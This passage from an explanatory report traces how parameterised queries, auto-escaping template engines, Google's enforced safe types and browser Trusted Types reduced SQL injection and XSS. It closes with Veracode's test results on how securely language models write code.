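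Mappers also have bugs. One of the vulnerability reports that Momeni and colleagues reviewed concerned a mapper that one of them had used extensively and believed to be secure. A single such bug can expose every application built on the library, as Drupal's did for sites on PostgreSQL. It can also be easy to fix. Drupal's developers added seven lines, and site owners only had to install the update.

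### How PHP projects build their queries

Joined query strings mostly contain values, which existing parameters can handle, rather than table names or sort orders, which would need better parameters. Anderson and Hills (2017), in *Query Construction Patterns in PHP*, examined 617 calls to `mysql_query` in ten open-source systems and classified 488 of them (79%) as mixing fixed text with variable parts. Of the 1,010 variable parts, 982 were plain values and only 17 were names of tables, columns or databases, so parameters could have replaced about 97% of them. These programs used the old extension, which had no parameters, so we can infer from the figures what programmers needed, but not whether they would have used a safer tool.

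Anderson (2018), in *Modeling and Analysis of SQL Queries in PHP Systems*, counted whole queries in 20 systems. Excluding one system that prefixed almost every table name with a variable, 55.2% of queries varied only in their values and 14.4% were fixed. Another 12.2% varied in their structure, such as the sort column. Most of the rest changed with the path taken through the program.

Momeni and colleagues studied far more code. Among about 1.08 million distinct PHP files from GitHub that contained SQL, 91% built at least one query by joining strings, compared with 42% for Java and 56% for C#. Only 6% of those PHP files joined a name. The 91% is not a vulnerability rate, because a file counted even if it joined only a constant. The search also looked for files that call a query function directly, so it would miss many programs that leave the SQL to a mapper. The researchers did not report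 how many files used prepared statements, because programmers often called prepared-statement libraries with joined input and no placeholders.

The researchers installed and attacked 40 PHP applications whose code joined a name, such as a table name or sort column, into the text of a query. They broke into 15 through the name and noticed that 14 others were exploitable in some other way. Sort columns were exploitable most often, in 9 of 11 applications, compared with 4 of 24 for table names. An attacker can send any text in place of a sort order, though programmers may well think of it as harmless because it usually comes from a menu.

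Public vulnerability reports also suggest that SQL injection results more often from failing to use parameters than from cases where parameters are unavailable. Of the 3,757 SQL injection reports published in 2022 and 2023, Momeni and colleagues could classify 2,841. Of these, 300 involved names, which cannot be passed as parameters. In most of the other 2,541, a parameter would presumably have prevented the flaw. In large programs, the cause was often a single query written without a prepared statement.

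None of this shows what share of PHP queries now use parameters. *Understanding Database Usage in PHP Systems* (Hills, 2019) describes a larger study that began with the 1,000 most-starred PHP projects on GitHub and collected 78 that used the old MySQL functions or mysqli. The study had not yet covered PDO or Doctrine, so the other popular projects may have used either of these, or no database at all.

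PHP gained query parameters with mysqli in PHP 5.0 (2004) and PDO in PHP 5.1 (2005), so programmers could choose between PDO and the old functions for ten years before PHP 7 removed the latter. In programs that use PDO or mysqli directly, the insecure way remained easy after PHP 7, because joining a value into `$pdo->query()` still takes only one line. For these programs, Paragon Initiative Enterprises was too generous in seeing PHP 7 as the point at which the secure way became easier than the insecure one. mysqli had no single call that takes a query and its values together until PHP 8.2, in 2022. Mappers did make parameters the default, but only for programmers who chose a mapper and avoided its raw methods.

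## Templates that escape by default

In plain PHP, programmers still have to remember to call `htmlspecialchars` each time they print a value. Template engines made escaping the default without any change to PHP. Each engine has its own small language for writing pages, so its developers can make printing a value also escape it. This stopped the most common kind of XSS, but HTML escaping is the wrong treatment for some parts of a page.

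### One line of Blade

Blade is the template engine that comes with Laravel. This is the comment page from the earlier XSS example as a Blade template:

```blade
<div class="comment">{{ $comment }}</div>
```

Blade compiles every template to plain PHP, as Laravel's *Blade Templates* explains. The line becomes:

```php
<div class="comment"><?php echo e($comment); ?></div>
```

The function `e` passes the value through `htmlspecialchars`. If an attacker posts the script from the earlier example, visitors' browsers receive this and display it as text:

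```html
<div class="comment">&lt;script&gt;alert(document.cookie)&lt;/script&gt;</div>
```

To print real markup, the programmer writes `{!! $comment !!}`, which compiles to a bare `echo`. Twig, the engine most Symfony applications use, works the same way, with `{{ comment }}` for escaped output and `{{ comment|raw }}` for raw. Frameworks in other languages made the same change:

| Engine or framework | Escaped | To print raw | Default since |
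|---|---|---|---|
| Django (Python) | `{{ comment }}` | the `safe` filter | 1.0, September 2008 |
| Rails (Ruby) | `<%= comment %>` | `<%= raw comment %>` | 3.0, August 2010 |
| Twig (PHP) | `{{ comment }}` | the `raw` filter | by 1.0, March 2011 |
| React (JavaScript) | `{comment}` | `dangerouslySetInnerHTML` | first public release, May 2013 |
| Blade (PHP) | `{{ $comment }}` | `{!! $comment !!}` | Laravel 5.0, February 2015 |

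Before Laravel 5.0, Blade's double braces printed raw text and escaping took triple braces. Laravel 5.0 made double braces escape their output, so a line copied from a Laravel 4 tutorial became safe without anyone editing the tutorial. The line is also safe when generated by a language model that learned it from the tutorial, whether or not the model would have added escaping otherwise.

### How Django and Rails made the change

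SmileyChris (2006), in *Proposal*, asked Django's developers to escape every template variable by default, because people will always forget to escape some. The replies resembled PHP's debates. Two developers warned of a false sense of security, and another thought anyone who forgot should simply be more careful. The proposal reminded James Bennett of magic quotes.

Simon Willison, one of Django's creators, drew a narrower lesson from magic quotes. He argued that setting them per server had made reusable PHP components nearly impossible to write. He wanted the choice made in the template, so that it would stay with the code. Another developer preferred an optional tag that would escape everything inside it. A participant called gabor replied that people who forget to escape a variable would forget the tag too. PHP's proposed escaping tag had the same weakness.

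By April 2007 even Bennett, who still disliked automatic escaping, accepted in *Escaping in templates* (2007) that Django would eventually have to adopt it. The change broke templates that printed HTML on purpose. Django's *Backwards-incompatible changes* gave wrapping the site's root template in `{% autoescape off %}` as a quick fix, which restored the old output but removed all the protection.

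Rails offered no such switch. When Koziarski (2009) proposed copying Django's default in *On-By-Default XSS escaping*, a developer with more than 600 templates asked to convert them gradually. Koziarski refused, saying developers should think about each place where they didn't want escaping. David (2010) credited Django with convincing the Rails team in *Rails 3.0*.

Both frameworks mark the HTML that their own functions generate, such as a finished link, as safe and escape everything else. Koziarski considered Ruby's built-in taint tracking but rejected it because database drivers tainted strings inconsistently. If a driver fails to taint a string, it leaves an XSS hole, whereas a missing safe mark produces visible tags on the page that people notice.

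*Potential XSS Vulnerability in Ruby on Rails Applications* (aaronp, 2011) reported that certain string operations could still leave a visitor's text marked as safe. The Rails team judged that few applications used these operations, and it released versions of Rails that blocked them.

### Why the place matters

A database can receive a query and its values separately, but a server sends a browser one string with markup and values already mixed. The template engine therefore has to escape the values, and the correct escaping depends on where each value appears in the page. *Analysis and Enforcement of Web Application Security Policies* (Weinberger, 2012) describes the browser as a set of parsers that pass text to one another. HTML escaping deals only with the HTML parser, but that parser hands link addresses, for example, to a URL parser, which may hand part of an address to the JavaScript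 parser.

| Where the value lands | Example | What gets past HTML escaping |
|---|---|---|
| Text | `<p>VALUE</p>` | Nothing |
| Quoted attribute | `<p title="VALUE">` | Nothing, if quote marks are escaped too |
| Unquoted attribute | `<p title=VALUE>` | A space, which lets the attacker add an attribute that runs a script |
| Link address | `<a href="VALUE">` | An address that starts with `javascript:` |
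| Script | `<script>show(VALUE)</script>` | Code that needs no quote marks or angle brackets |
| Style | `<p style="color: VALUE">` | Extra style rules, which can hide or cover parts of the page |

Some values land in two of these places at once. Weinberger gives the example of a blog that hides each comment until a visitor clicks on it:

```html
<div onclick='displayComment("VALUE", this)'>
```

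A page places an attacker's comment in a JavaScript string inside an HTML attribute. The server correctly converts a double quote in the comment to `&quot;`, but the browser converts it back before passing the attribute's contents to the JavaScript parser. The quote then closes the string, and whatever follows it runs as code. A safe page would have to escape the comment for JavaScript first and then for HTML.

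Twig has separate escaping strategies for scripts, styles, URLs and unquoted attributes, but the programmer has to remember to choose the right one. If they put a value in a script and forget to write `|e('js')`, Twig applies HTML escaping, which may not make the value safe there.

### A correctly escaped link

Suppose a site lets users add a website to their profile and prints the address like this:

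```blade
<a href="{{ $user->website }}">My website</a>
```

An attacker enters `javascript:alert('hacked')`. Blade escapes the two quote marks, and the browser receives:

```html
<a href="javascript:alert(&#039;hacked&#039;)">My website</a>
```

The attack then takes three steps:

1. The browser reads the attribute and turns each `&#039;` back into a quote mark.
2. A visitor clicks the link. The browser looks at the start of the address to see what kind it is and finds `javascript:`.
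3. It runs the rest of the address as a script, with the site's privileges.

Blade did its job here. The value never breaks out of the attribute, and the page contains no markup that the programmer did not write. But the attacker didn't need any markup, because a link address can itself be a program. The remedy is to check the address before printing it:

```php
$href = preg_match('#^https?://#i', $url) ? $url : '#';
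```

This accepts only web addresses. Searching for the word `javascript:` instead would be a mistake, because browsers ignore tabs and line breaks inside it.

React had the same gap, although its *Introducing JSX* told programmers that embedding user input was safe. Version 16.9 began to warn about `javascript:` links, and React (2019) gave nearly the same profile example, but the links still worked. Version 19 blocks them, and its upgrade guide lists this as a breaking change (React, 2024). It became stable in December 2024, eleven years after React's first release. To block a link, React replaces the attacker's address with another `javascript:` address that only raises an error (sebmarkbage, 2023).

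### Engines that read the page

An engine can choose the escaping itself if it parses the page around each value, an approach called contextual auto-escaping. The standard library of Google's Go language includes such an engine, html/template. Go's *Package template* shows how it treats a link to a search, where `{{.}}` stands for the value:

```html
<a href="/search?q={{.}}">{{.}}</a>
```

Before filling in any value, the engine works through the template much as a browser would and keeps track of where it is. It finds the first `{{.}}` inside a link address and the second in ordinary text, and rewrites the line:

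```html
<a href="/search?q={{. | urlescaper | attrescaper}}">{{. | htmlescaper}}</a>
```

The engine handled the two values differently even though the programmer typed the same thing both times. If a value goes into a script without quote marks, the engine adds them. If a value starts a link address, the engine checks the kind of address, so the profile attack above would produce a dead link to `#ZgotmplZ`, a marker that developers can search for.

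Sometimes the engine cannot tell where a value will land. In this template, `{{.X}}` is either part of a link address or ordinary text, depending on a condition:

```html
{{if .C}}<a href="{{end}}{{.X}}
```

Go refuses to run the template and returns an error, while Blade and Twig would HTML-escape the value and carry on. To mark a string as trusted in Go, a programmer converts it to a type such as `template.HTML` or `template.URL`, and a reviewer can search for those names. The engine treats the template itself as trusted, so it offers no protection against a dangerous script written there.

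*Context-Sensitive Auto-Sanitization in Web Templating Languages Using Type Qualifiers* (Samuel, Saxena and Song, 2011) develops the same idea for Closure Templates, the engine behind Gmail and other Google products. In PHP, Latte, the engine of the Czech framework Nette, also chooses its escaping by context, but Blade and Twig are far more widely used.

### What real applications needed

In 2011 Weinberger and five colleagues published a study, reprinted in the thesis, of how well web frameworks suited the pages that applications produce. They examined 14 frameworks and eight popular PHP applications, the largest with 532,000 lines of code. They ran the applications on a modified PHP interpreter and parsed the resulting pages as a browser would, to find where the applications put untrusted data.

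Only seven of the 14 frameworks had any automatic protection, and four of those treated every value the same way. Django applied the protection in the template. CodeIgniter and ASP.NET filtered data as it arrived, and a Rails plugin filtered it before saving it to the database, so these three repeated the main mistake of magic quotes. The remaining frameworks, GWT, Ctemplate and ClearSilver, varied the treatment by context. Google had built or used all three.

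Most of the frameworks lacked escaping functions that the applications needed. Five of the eight applications put untrusted data in all five kinds of place that the researchers tracked, including scripts and whole link addresses. Nine of the 14 frameworks supplied escaping functions only for ordinary HTML and for parts of a link address. Even a perfect function for each kind of place would not have been enough, because what the applications allowed there also depended on the user. WordPress, for instance, let authors put images in their posts but did not let anonymous commenters put them in comments.

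The team also checked how often Django's HTML escaping suited the place where it was applied in ten randomly chosen Django applications. In each application, it suited between 66% and 85% of the places where a value was printed. The study's figures imply that, across all ten, escaping was unsuitable for about a quarter of 1,649 places, and that about two thirds of these were whole link addresses. Developers switched escaping off far less often, by marking a value as safe in about 3% of places.

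Those are places where HTML escaping was inadequate, not confirmed flaws. The researchers did not check whether an attacker could control each value, and they saw developers adding protection by hand in most of these places. That protection could also be wrong. In GRAMPS, a genealogy program, a developer had called Django's HTML escaping function on a link address, but that function does not block `javascript:` links.

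New frameworks now normally escape by default, React blocks the link attack, and Django has a filter for passing data to scripts safely. But Django and Blade still apply HTML escaping wherever a value appears in the page. *DjangoChecker* (2020) introduced a tool that follows input through a running application and uses a browser model to determine where it ends up. The tool found previously unknown flaws caused by unsuitable escaping in seven of eight mature Django applications.

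### Ways round the engine

Auto-escaping protects output only if it passes through the template engine and nobody has switched escaping off. Raw tags are the most visible way around it. They have a legitimate use on sites that let people format their comments, where escaping would display the formatting tags as text. Such a site needs a separate cleaner that keeps harmless tags and removes the rest. Weinberger recommends cleaners that work from a list of what is allowed. CodeIgniter's cleaner used a list of forbidden strings, including `document.cookie`, which an attacker could get around by writing `document['cookie']`.

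Blade also allows ordinary PHP inside a template. A programmer who types `<?= $comment ?>` there out of habit gets unescaped output, and a search for `{!!` won't find it.

React gave its escape hatch an alarming name, and using it takes more typing than the safe form:

```jsx
<div>{comment}</div>
<div dangerouslySetInnerHTML={{ __html: comment }} />
```

Scripts can also change a page after the browser has loaded it, when a template engine on the server has already finished its work:

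```js
box.innerHTML = comment;     // the browser parses it as markup
box.textContent = comment;   // the browser treats it as text
```

A `<script>` tag inserted through `innerHTML` does not run, but Abramov warns that `innerHTML` is still unsafe, because an error handler on an inserted image tag does run. `textContent` is a web page's closest equivalent to a query parameter, since the browser never parses the value.

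Weinberger and colleagues found that `innerHTML` could undo correct escaping. The forum software phpBB3 escaped the text of a tooltip and put it in an attribute. A script on the page then read the attribute, which the browser had correctly decoded, and wrote the decoded text to `innerHTML`. None of the 14 frameworks protected against this kind of flaw. Some browsers can now block unsafe writes to `innerHTML` through a feature called Trusted Types.

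React's escaping may also miss data that a server passes to a script, according to 18F's *Output encoding*, a US government engineering guide. A server often puts a page's starting data inside a `<script>` block as JSON, a text format for structured data. If a user's comment in that data contains `</script>`, the browser ends the block there and reads the rest of the comment as HTML.

Finally, a program can build HTML as a string and never call the engine. This is a complete search page in Laravel:

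```php
Route::get('/search', function () {
    return '<p>No results for ' . request('q') . '</p>';
});
```

Laravel sends the string to the browser as a web page, so if a link has a script in `q`, the script runs in the browser of anyone who clicks it. Putting the string into a template doesn't necessarily prevent this. If a function returns `'<b>' . $name . '</b>'` and a template prints the result with `{{ }}`, visitors see the `<b>` tags on the page. The safe fix is to move the tags into the template and print only the name with `{{ }}`. The more obvious fix, switching to `{!! !!}`, also makes the name bold but prints it unescaped.

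## Enforced rules and the measured decline of injection flaws

The Laravel search page at the end of the previous section bypassed Blade because Laravel will send any string to the browser as a web page. An enforced rule would stop that page by making the sink accept only values produced by a safe tool, rather than any string. Google has built such rules into its own development tools, and its records are the best evidence here that a change of tools can reduce injection flaws. The figures for the rest of the web are much harder to interpret.

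### A query type that user input cannot enter

In many programming languages every value has a type, such as number or string, and a compiler checks that the types match before the program can run. The special string type that Google's query function requires is called `TrustedSqlString`. Kern explains the design with examples in Go. With simplified names, the order query from earlier would look like this:

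```go
q := safesql.New("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = ?")
db.Query(q, id)                                            // compiles

q = safesql.New("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = " + id)   // does not compile
```

The parameter of `New` has a private type that behaves like a string but that code outside the library cannot name. Go automatically converts text written directly in the program to this type, but it does not convert string variables. Joining `id` to the text produces an ordinary string, which `New` does not accept, so the order number can reach the database only as a query parameter.

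A query starts as text from the source code, and the functions that extend it can add only more source-code text, so the finished query contains nothing a visitor typed. This holds even for inputs nobody thought to test. Venema's taint tracking, by contrast, could flag an unsafe line only when the program ran it.

The new type would achieve little if programmers could still pass a string to the old query function, so Google's build tools also reject calls to that function in application code. Kern wants the error message to name the safe replacement, so that programmers learn about it when they need it. PHP has never rejected such calls, and even under the `is_literal` proposal, `mysqli_query` would still have accepted any string.

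The ban also blocks unsafe helper functions. Kern's example is `getWidgetsBy`, which takes a search condition as text and joins it into a query. Without the rule, a reviewer would have to check every call to it for possible injection flaws, along with the code that calls its callers. Under the rule, the helper compiles only if its condition also has the trusted type.

### Pages, scripts and exceptions

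*Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* describes a matching type for web pages, `SafeHtml`. Google's contextual template engines produce it, and the functions that send a page to the browser require it. Code that built a search page by joining HTML tags to the visitor's search term would fail to compile.

Scripts in the browser have far more sinks. In *If It's Not Secure, It Should Not Compile*, Wang, Bangert and Kern sort them into five kinds, depending on whether the browser runs the string as code, follows it as a link, loads a resource from it, parses it as HTML or applies it as a style. Six safe types cover the five kinds. A value that is safe as HTML does not automatically count as a safe link address.

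Google's compilers reject every direct assignment to `innerHTML`, wherever the text came from. The check doesn't trace strings back to their origins to allow the harmless ones, because those paths often run through servers and databases, where analysers can't follow them. This makes the check fast enough to run on every build, and a long or obscure path can't cause it to miss an assignment. It does use type information to avoid needless errors. For instance, it allows any address as the source of an image, because no modern browser runs a script from there.

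To add a file to the compiler's list of exceptions, developers have to convince a security expert that no safe function would work and that the code is simple enough to judge. Over five months in 2018 and 2019, soon after the rule became compulsory, reviewers received fewer than eight requests a week on average, while Google's programmers submitted around 10,000 changes to JavaScript files a week. By the end of 2020, the list covered less than 1% of more than a million JavaScript files, and most of the listed files predated the rule.

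A programmer can still bypass the rules deliberately. In TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types, the compiler accepts code that relabels the page's address as a plain object and then assigns a `javascript:` link to it. Wang and colleagues rely on code review to catch such unusual code.

They also list the conditions that made the rule easy for Google to enforce, such as compulsory code review, a single repository and one build system for everybody. Few PHP projects have all of these. Kern suggests that a small project could search each change for forbidden function names before accepting it.

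### LiteralString and Trusted Types

Python has had its own version of the query type since 2022. `LiteralString` covers text written in the program and anything built only from such text, and a database function can require it:

```python
def run(query: LiteralString, values: tuple = ()): ...

run("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = %s", (order_id,))   # accepted
run("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = " + order_id)       # type error
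```

Python ignores these labels when the program runs. A separate type checker reports the error, and if it doesn't know the type of `order_id`, it lets the joined query through. How well the label protects a project therefore depends on the build process. The label is close to an enforced rule if the team rejects all code with type errors, but it does little more than a comment would if the team never runs the checker. The same is true of the similar checks in the PHP analysers Psalm and PHPStan.

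Trusted Types moves the check into the browser. A site switches it on by sending this header with its pages:

```
Content-Security-Policy: require-trusted-types-for 'script'
```

From then on, the browser raises an error when a script assigns a plain string to `innerHTML` or a similar sink. It accepts only special objects, which come from functions the site has registered as policies:

```js
const policy = trustedTypes.createPolicy('comments', {
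  createHTML: text => clean(text)
});
box.innerHTML = comment;                      // error
box.innerHTML = policy.createHTML(comment);   // accepted
```

The browser does not check that `clean` removes anything, so a policy that returned its input unchanged would satisfy the rule without protecting anyone. But reviewers can read a few policies instead of every line that touches the page, and the site can list the allowed policies in its headers.

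Support for Trusted Types was incomplete across the major browsers until February 2026, when Firefox 148 came out. Frédéric Wang (2025), in *Intent to ship*, had announced that Firefox would turn the feature on by default from that version, following Chromium, the basis of Chrome and Edge, in version 83 and Safari in version 26. web.dev's *February 2026 Baseline monthly digest* (2026) listed Trusted Types among the features that had gained support in all major browser engines that month. "On by default" means only that the browser will act on the header, so a site that doesn't send it gets no protection.

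The same Firefox release added `setHTML`, a function that cleans markup before inserting it. Mozilla's *Goodbye innerHTML, Hello setHTML* (2026) explains that a site can allow `setHTML` while blocking the unsafe ways of inserting HTML, often without writing a complicated policy.

Trusted Types would not help the PHP comment page from the first section. It governs what scripts do to a page after the page reaches the browser, but the server had already written the attacker's script into the HTML.

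### Nine versions of one website

In 2024 CISA and the FBI adopted the argument for secure defaults in their official advice. In a March alert on SQL injection, they urged manufacturers to use parameterised queries throughout their products, and in a September alert on XSS, they recommended frameworks that handle escaping. Both times, they treated the flaw as a class that manufacturers can eliminate rather than a series of separate mistakes. Their reasoning about the mechanisms is sound, but it doesn't show how many flaws the defaults have prevented.

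In *Exploring the Relationship Between Web Application Development Tools and Security*, Finifter and Wagner (2011) compared nine versions of the same web application, built with different tools for an earlier programming contest. Nine professional teams had each spent 30 hours building a small community site where members took a personality test and looked for others to contact. Three teams used PHP, three Java and three Perl. Finifter read the code of all nine programs in random order and wrote a working attack for each flaw he suspected. The researchers then ran an automatic attack tool on every site. Together the two methods found 91 flaws, including injection flaws and flaws in password storage and login checks.

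| Language | Flaws in each team's program | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Java | 4, 5, 8 | 17 |
| PHP | 10, 10, 12 | 32 |
| Perl | 4, 5, 33 | 42 |

Despite the totals, the overall test showed no significant relationship between language and number of flaws (p = 0.59, meaning that chance alone would produce differences this large more than half the time). Most of the Perl total came from one team, whose program had no protection against XSS. Every Java program had fewer flaws than every PHP program, and that comparison was significant on its own (p = 0.033). Finifter and Wagner put little weight on it because they had tested 19 hypotheses and found three significant results, when chance alone would produce about one.

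Neither XSS nor SQL injection differed significantly between languages. The whole collection contained only four SQL injection flaws, in two programs, so a real difference in SQL injection would have been very hard to detect.

The researchers also graded how much each team's framework helped against each kind of flaw. They gave the lowest grade to functions that the programmer had to call every time, like `htmlspecialchars`. The higher grades, in ascending order, went to protection that the programmer could switch on once for the whole program, protection that was on unless switched off, and protection that could not be switched off. Teams whose frameworks gave more help did not have significantly fewer XSS or SQL injection flaws.

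That null result doesn't extend to automatic protection like Blade's escaping, which the study could not test. With one exception, the frameworks in the contest offered either nothing against injection or a function that developers had to call by hand, so the study compared no protection with manual protection. Finifter and Wagner acknowledged this limit and named Django's auto-escaping as something to study next.

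Their evidence for automatic protection comes from other kinds of flaw. One was cross-site request forgery, in which another site makes a visitor's browser send a request the visitor didn't intend. The only two programs that resisted it were the only two whose frameworks offered any help. Likewise, the only two programs that handled login sessions insecurely were the two whose frameworks gave no support. If framework support made no difference, each match would have had a 1 in 36 chance of occurring. But for one of the two programs that resisted forged requests, the framework only provided a function that programmers had to call by hand, so that result is weaker evidence for automatic protection.

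For 30 of the 91 flaws in the study, the team had used the right protective function correctly elsewhere in the same program. Those programmers knew the precaution but missed a place where it was needed, so it is not obvious that more training would have helped them.

### Google's before and after

Google's figures cover XSS and SQL injection under strong protection. According to *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety*, a large application such as Gmail tended to have tens of XSS flaws a year in the early 2010s. By 2024, all applications on the hardened frameworks together had a number in the low single digits. In 2025, Kern put the average over the past several years at less than one report a year across hundreds of complex applications. The two recent figures don't quite match, but both are lower than the number a single large application used to have.

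Wang and colleagues followed one product more closely. Its team had a few dozen programmers working on the browser side and spent about a year converting the code. The product's browser scripts had ten reported XSS flaws in the year before the conversion, two during it and one in the year after. If nothing had changed, the probability of a split at least as lopsided as ten to one would be about 1 in 170, so luck is a poor explanation. The choice of product is a bigger concern, because this team was one of the most enthusiastic in the company. A year spent rewriting the riskiest code would also probably have removed some flaws under any rule.

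Reports can also drop because flaws become harder to exploit. Google (2025), in the description of a conference talk, named Trusted Types and a strict Content Security Policy as its two biggest run-time protections against XSS. A strict policy tells the browser which scripts may run, so an injected script often does nothing even when the page has a flaw. A researcher whose script is blocked may never report the flaw. Some of the fall in XSS reports could therefore be due to blocked attacks rather than better code.

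Browsers have no such protection against SQL injection, so Google's decade without a report of it is easier to interpret. But Kern gives no count from before the change, so it is unclear how many reports there would have been without it.

### Why the rankings haven't moved

The public rankings appear to contradict this. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks XSS first, as in the previous year, and SQL injection second, up from third. According to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025), vulnerability records attributed to XSS increased by more than 3,000 in a year, and those attributed to SQL injection by almost 1,000.

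These are counts of records in the CVE list, the public register of known vulnerabilities, and they can rise while software gets safer. Suppose that 10,000 web programs are in use and 10% of them have a reported XSS flaw. Ten years later, 40,000 programs are in use and 5% have one. The list now gains 2,000 reports instead of 1,000, although the risk in each program has halved. Nobody knows how many programs are in use, so MITRE's counts can't be converted into a rate.

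Changes in labelling also affect the counts. The organisations that publish vulnerability records named the kind of weakness behind the flaw in 53% of records in the 2024 data and 67% in the 2025 data. An XSS flaw without that label might not have counted as XSS. MITRE also warns that organisations publishing large numbers of records may label them in their own way. Its ranking combines the number of records with their average severity, so XSS comes first partly because it has so many records. But MITRE lists only seven XSS flaws and four SQL injection flaws from its data that also appear in CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have used.

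OWASP's ranking avoids one of these problems. For OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), testing companies supplied results for more than 2.8 million applications, and OWASP counted how many had at least one flaw of each kind. This gives the share of tested applications with each kind of flaw, though not the share of all applications. An application with 4,000 XSS flaws counts the same as one with a single XSS flaw, so reducing 4,000 flaws to one would not change the result.

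Rank in the OWASP Top 10 measures only how a problem compares with others, so it can stay the same while every problem on the list shrinks. Injection fell from third place to fifth between the 2021 and 2025 editions because misconfiguration and software supply chains overtook it. Its position relative to the other categories did not change. Supply chains rose because of a vote among practitioners, not test data. Comparisons with older editions are even less reliable because, as Invicti points out, OWASP has counted XSS as part of injection only since 2021.

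Much new software also lacks the safer defaults. WordPress has no built-in auto-escaping template engine, so plugin developers typically print values with PHP's `echo` and must remember to call a function such as `esc_html` each time. They must also remember to call WordPress's `prepare` function for queries they write by hand. This is the weakest kind of help on Finifter and Wagner's scale, and the teams in their contest kept forgetting to use it. Flaws in these plugins are recorded in the same register as flaws in Laravel or Django applications, so they can hide a real improvement in those applications.

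### What else could explain a decline

Even where injection flaws have clearly become rarer, other things changed over the same years. Companies bought scanners, which find flaws before release and leave fewer for outsiders to report. Researchers who use the same scanners, however, report more flaws. Companies also trained their programmers. Developers who chose a framework with strong defaults may have been more careful to begin with, and the teams that Finifter and Wagner studied also chose their own languages and frameworks.

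Bounties, the rewards companies pay for reported flaws, mostly tend to increase reports, since they give people a reason to look. According to Weichselbaum's *Modern security features for web apps*, XSS accounted for 35.6% of the money Google paid in bounties in 2018. With that much money on offer, it is unlikely that reports declined because researchers lost interest, at least at first. Some researchers may well move on once a product has a reputation for being hard to break.

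A comparison within Google best answers these doubts. Wang and colleagues divided reported XSS flaws in browser scripts between old code that was exempt from the compiler rule and code that followed it. Between 2018 and 2020 the amount of exempt code shrank, but its share of these flaws grew considerably. If the rule had made no difference, that share should have shrunk roughly in proportion to the amount of exempt code. Over the same period, XSS in browser scripts became a smaller part of all the serious flaws that outsiders reported.

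Both kinds of code belonged to the same company, with the same bounty programme and much the same training, so these factors can't easily explain the difference. Age might explain some of it, since old code may have had more flaws for reasons unrelated to the rule. The exempt files were also the ones that called dangerous functions directly, but the rule is meant to confine those calls to listed places. Because the unsafe form also doesn't compile, there is a strong case that enforcement caused much of the fall in XSS in Google's new code.

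The case for ordinary framework defaults is weaker, because a programmer can use a raw template tag or a raw query without anyone's permission. It rests mainly on how the defaults work and on what testers report. *OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026), by the security consultancy NVISO, remarks that with modern frameworks, developers almost have to make an extra effort to introduce SQL injection or XSS. The security firm GMO Flatt Security sorted 2024 XSS reports on the bounty platform HackerOne by cause and found that developers still introduce these flaws, including some of the plain HTML kind that the frameworks' built-in escaping is meant to prevent.

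## What models write when nobody mentions security

Language models now usually write parameterised queries when given an ordinary programming request, but they escape output much less reliably. Their XSS results also depend heavily on whether their code uses a template engine, so a model's test score often partly reflects the framework.

### Eighty fill-in tasks

The longest series of tests comes from a company that sells code scanners. For Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), researchers took single functions, removed part of each one and left a comment describing what the missing code should do. The model saw only this code and an instruction to fill the gap. An SQL injection task might look like this invented example:

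```python
def find_orders(cursor, city):
    # Fetch all orders from the given city
```

A model can join `city` into the query or pass it as a parameter. Both versions return the right orders for an ordinary city, so nothing in the request favours the safe one. Veracode tested only kinds of flaw where the model has such a choice. It left out path manipulation, for example, because a model cannot determine which files an application should let visitors open.

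The test has 80 tasks, five for each combination of four flaws and four languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python, but not PHP). The flaws are SQL injection, XSS, weak cryptography and log injection, in which an attacker uses line breaks or similar characters to forge entries in a program's log. The company compiles the answers where necessary and runs its own static analyser on them.

Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, sets the summer results beside those that the company published on 29 October 2026, in a post titled "GenAI Code Security Fall 2026". The figures are the share of answers in which the analyser found no flaw of the kind tested:

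| Flaw | Summer 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection | 83% | 83.7% |
| XSS | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 12% | 12.6% |

The XSS failure rate has hardly changed since the series began. In July 2025, Veracode reported that models failed 86% of the XSS tasks. SQL injection results improved until about late 2024 and then levelled off.

General programming ability makes little difference to security. In the summer report, 99.9% of answers compiled, but models built for coding scored 51% on security overall, compared with 52% for general-purpose models. Models with more than 100 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) scored 53%, and those with fewer than 20 billion scored 51%. Models that reason step by step before answering scored somewhat higher, at 56%, compared with 51% for the rest.

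### Does a model have to trace the data?

Veracode attributes the gap between SQL injection and XSS to what a model needs to know. A parameter is always safer than a joined string, wherever the value came from, so a model can learn it as a local pattern. To decide whether a value needs escaping in a page, the company argues, a model has to trace the value through the application. Here is another invented task:

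```js
function showLabel(res, label) {
  // Send the label to the browser as a heading
}
```

If `label` comes from a fixed list in the program, printing it unchanged is harmless. If a visitor typed it, the function needs to escape it. If another function has already escaped it, escaping it again would make the name O'Reilly appear on the page as `O&#039;Reilly`. The model isn't given this information. According to Veracode, it either guesses from variable names that appeared in its training data or doesn't escape at all. The company tried to avoid names that gave too many hints, so a model that would escape `userComment` may well print `label` unescaped.

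The company then calls this an architectural limitation that more training data won't solve. That goes too far for XSS. Blade doesn't track where a value came from either, so it escapes every value. A model could also escape every value it puts into HTML, and that rule would be nearly as local as using a placeholder. It would sometimes escape a value twice or display tags that the programmer wanted the browser to interpret, but those mistakes, unlike a missing escape, are visible on the page.

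Tracing would still help a model with harder cases, such as a site that allows some formatting in comments but not scripts, and with deciding when an exception to the rule is safe. According to Vonk, Chris Wysopal of Veracode commented that models have to identify user input and follow it to its destination, and that the October gains on XSS don't yet prove they can. That seems right, but models could reduce XSS a great deal without this ability, as template engines did.

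### What the averages cover

Veracode designed the fill-in tasks to isolate the model's own choice. It expected that a model given a file full of database queries would copy the method already used there, so it removed that influence. The tasks also leave out the template engine that a real project would probably have. If a Laravel programmer asks for a heading, the natural answer is a Blade template containing `{{ $label }}`, which is safe even if the model doesn't add any escaping itself. An 18% pass rate on isolated functions therefore doesn't mean that 82% of pages written by models have an XSS flaw.

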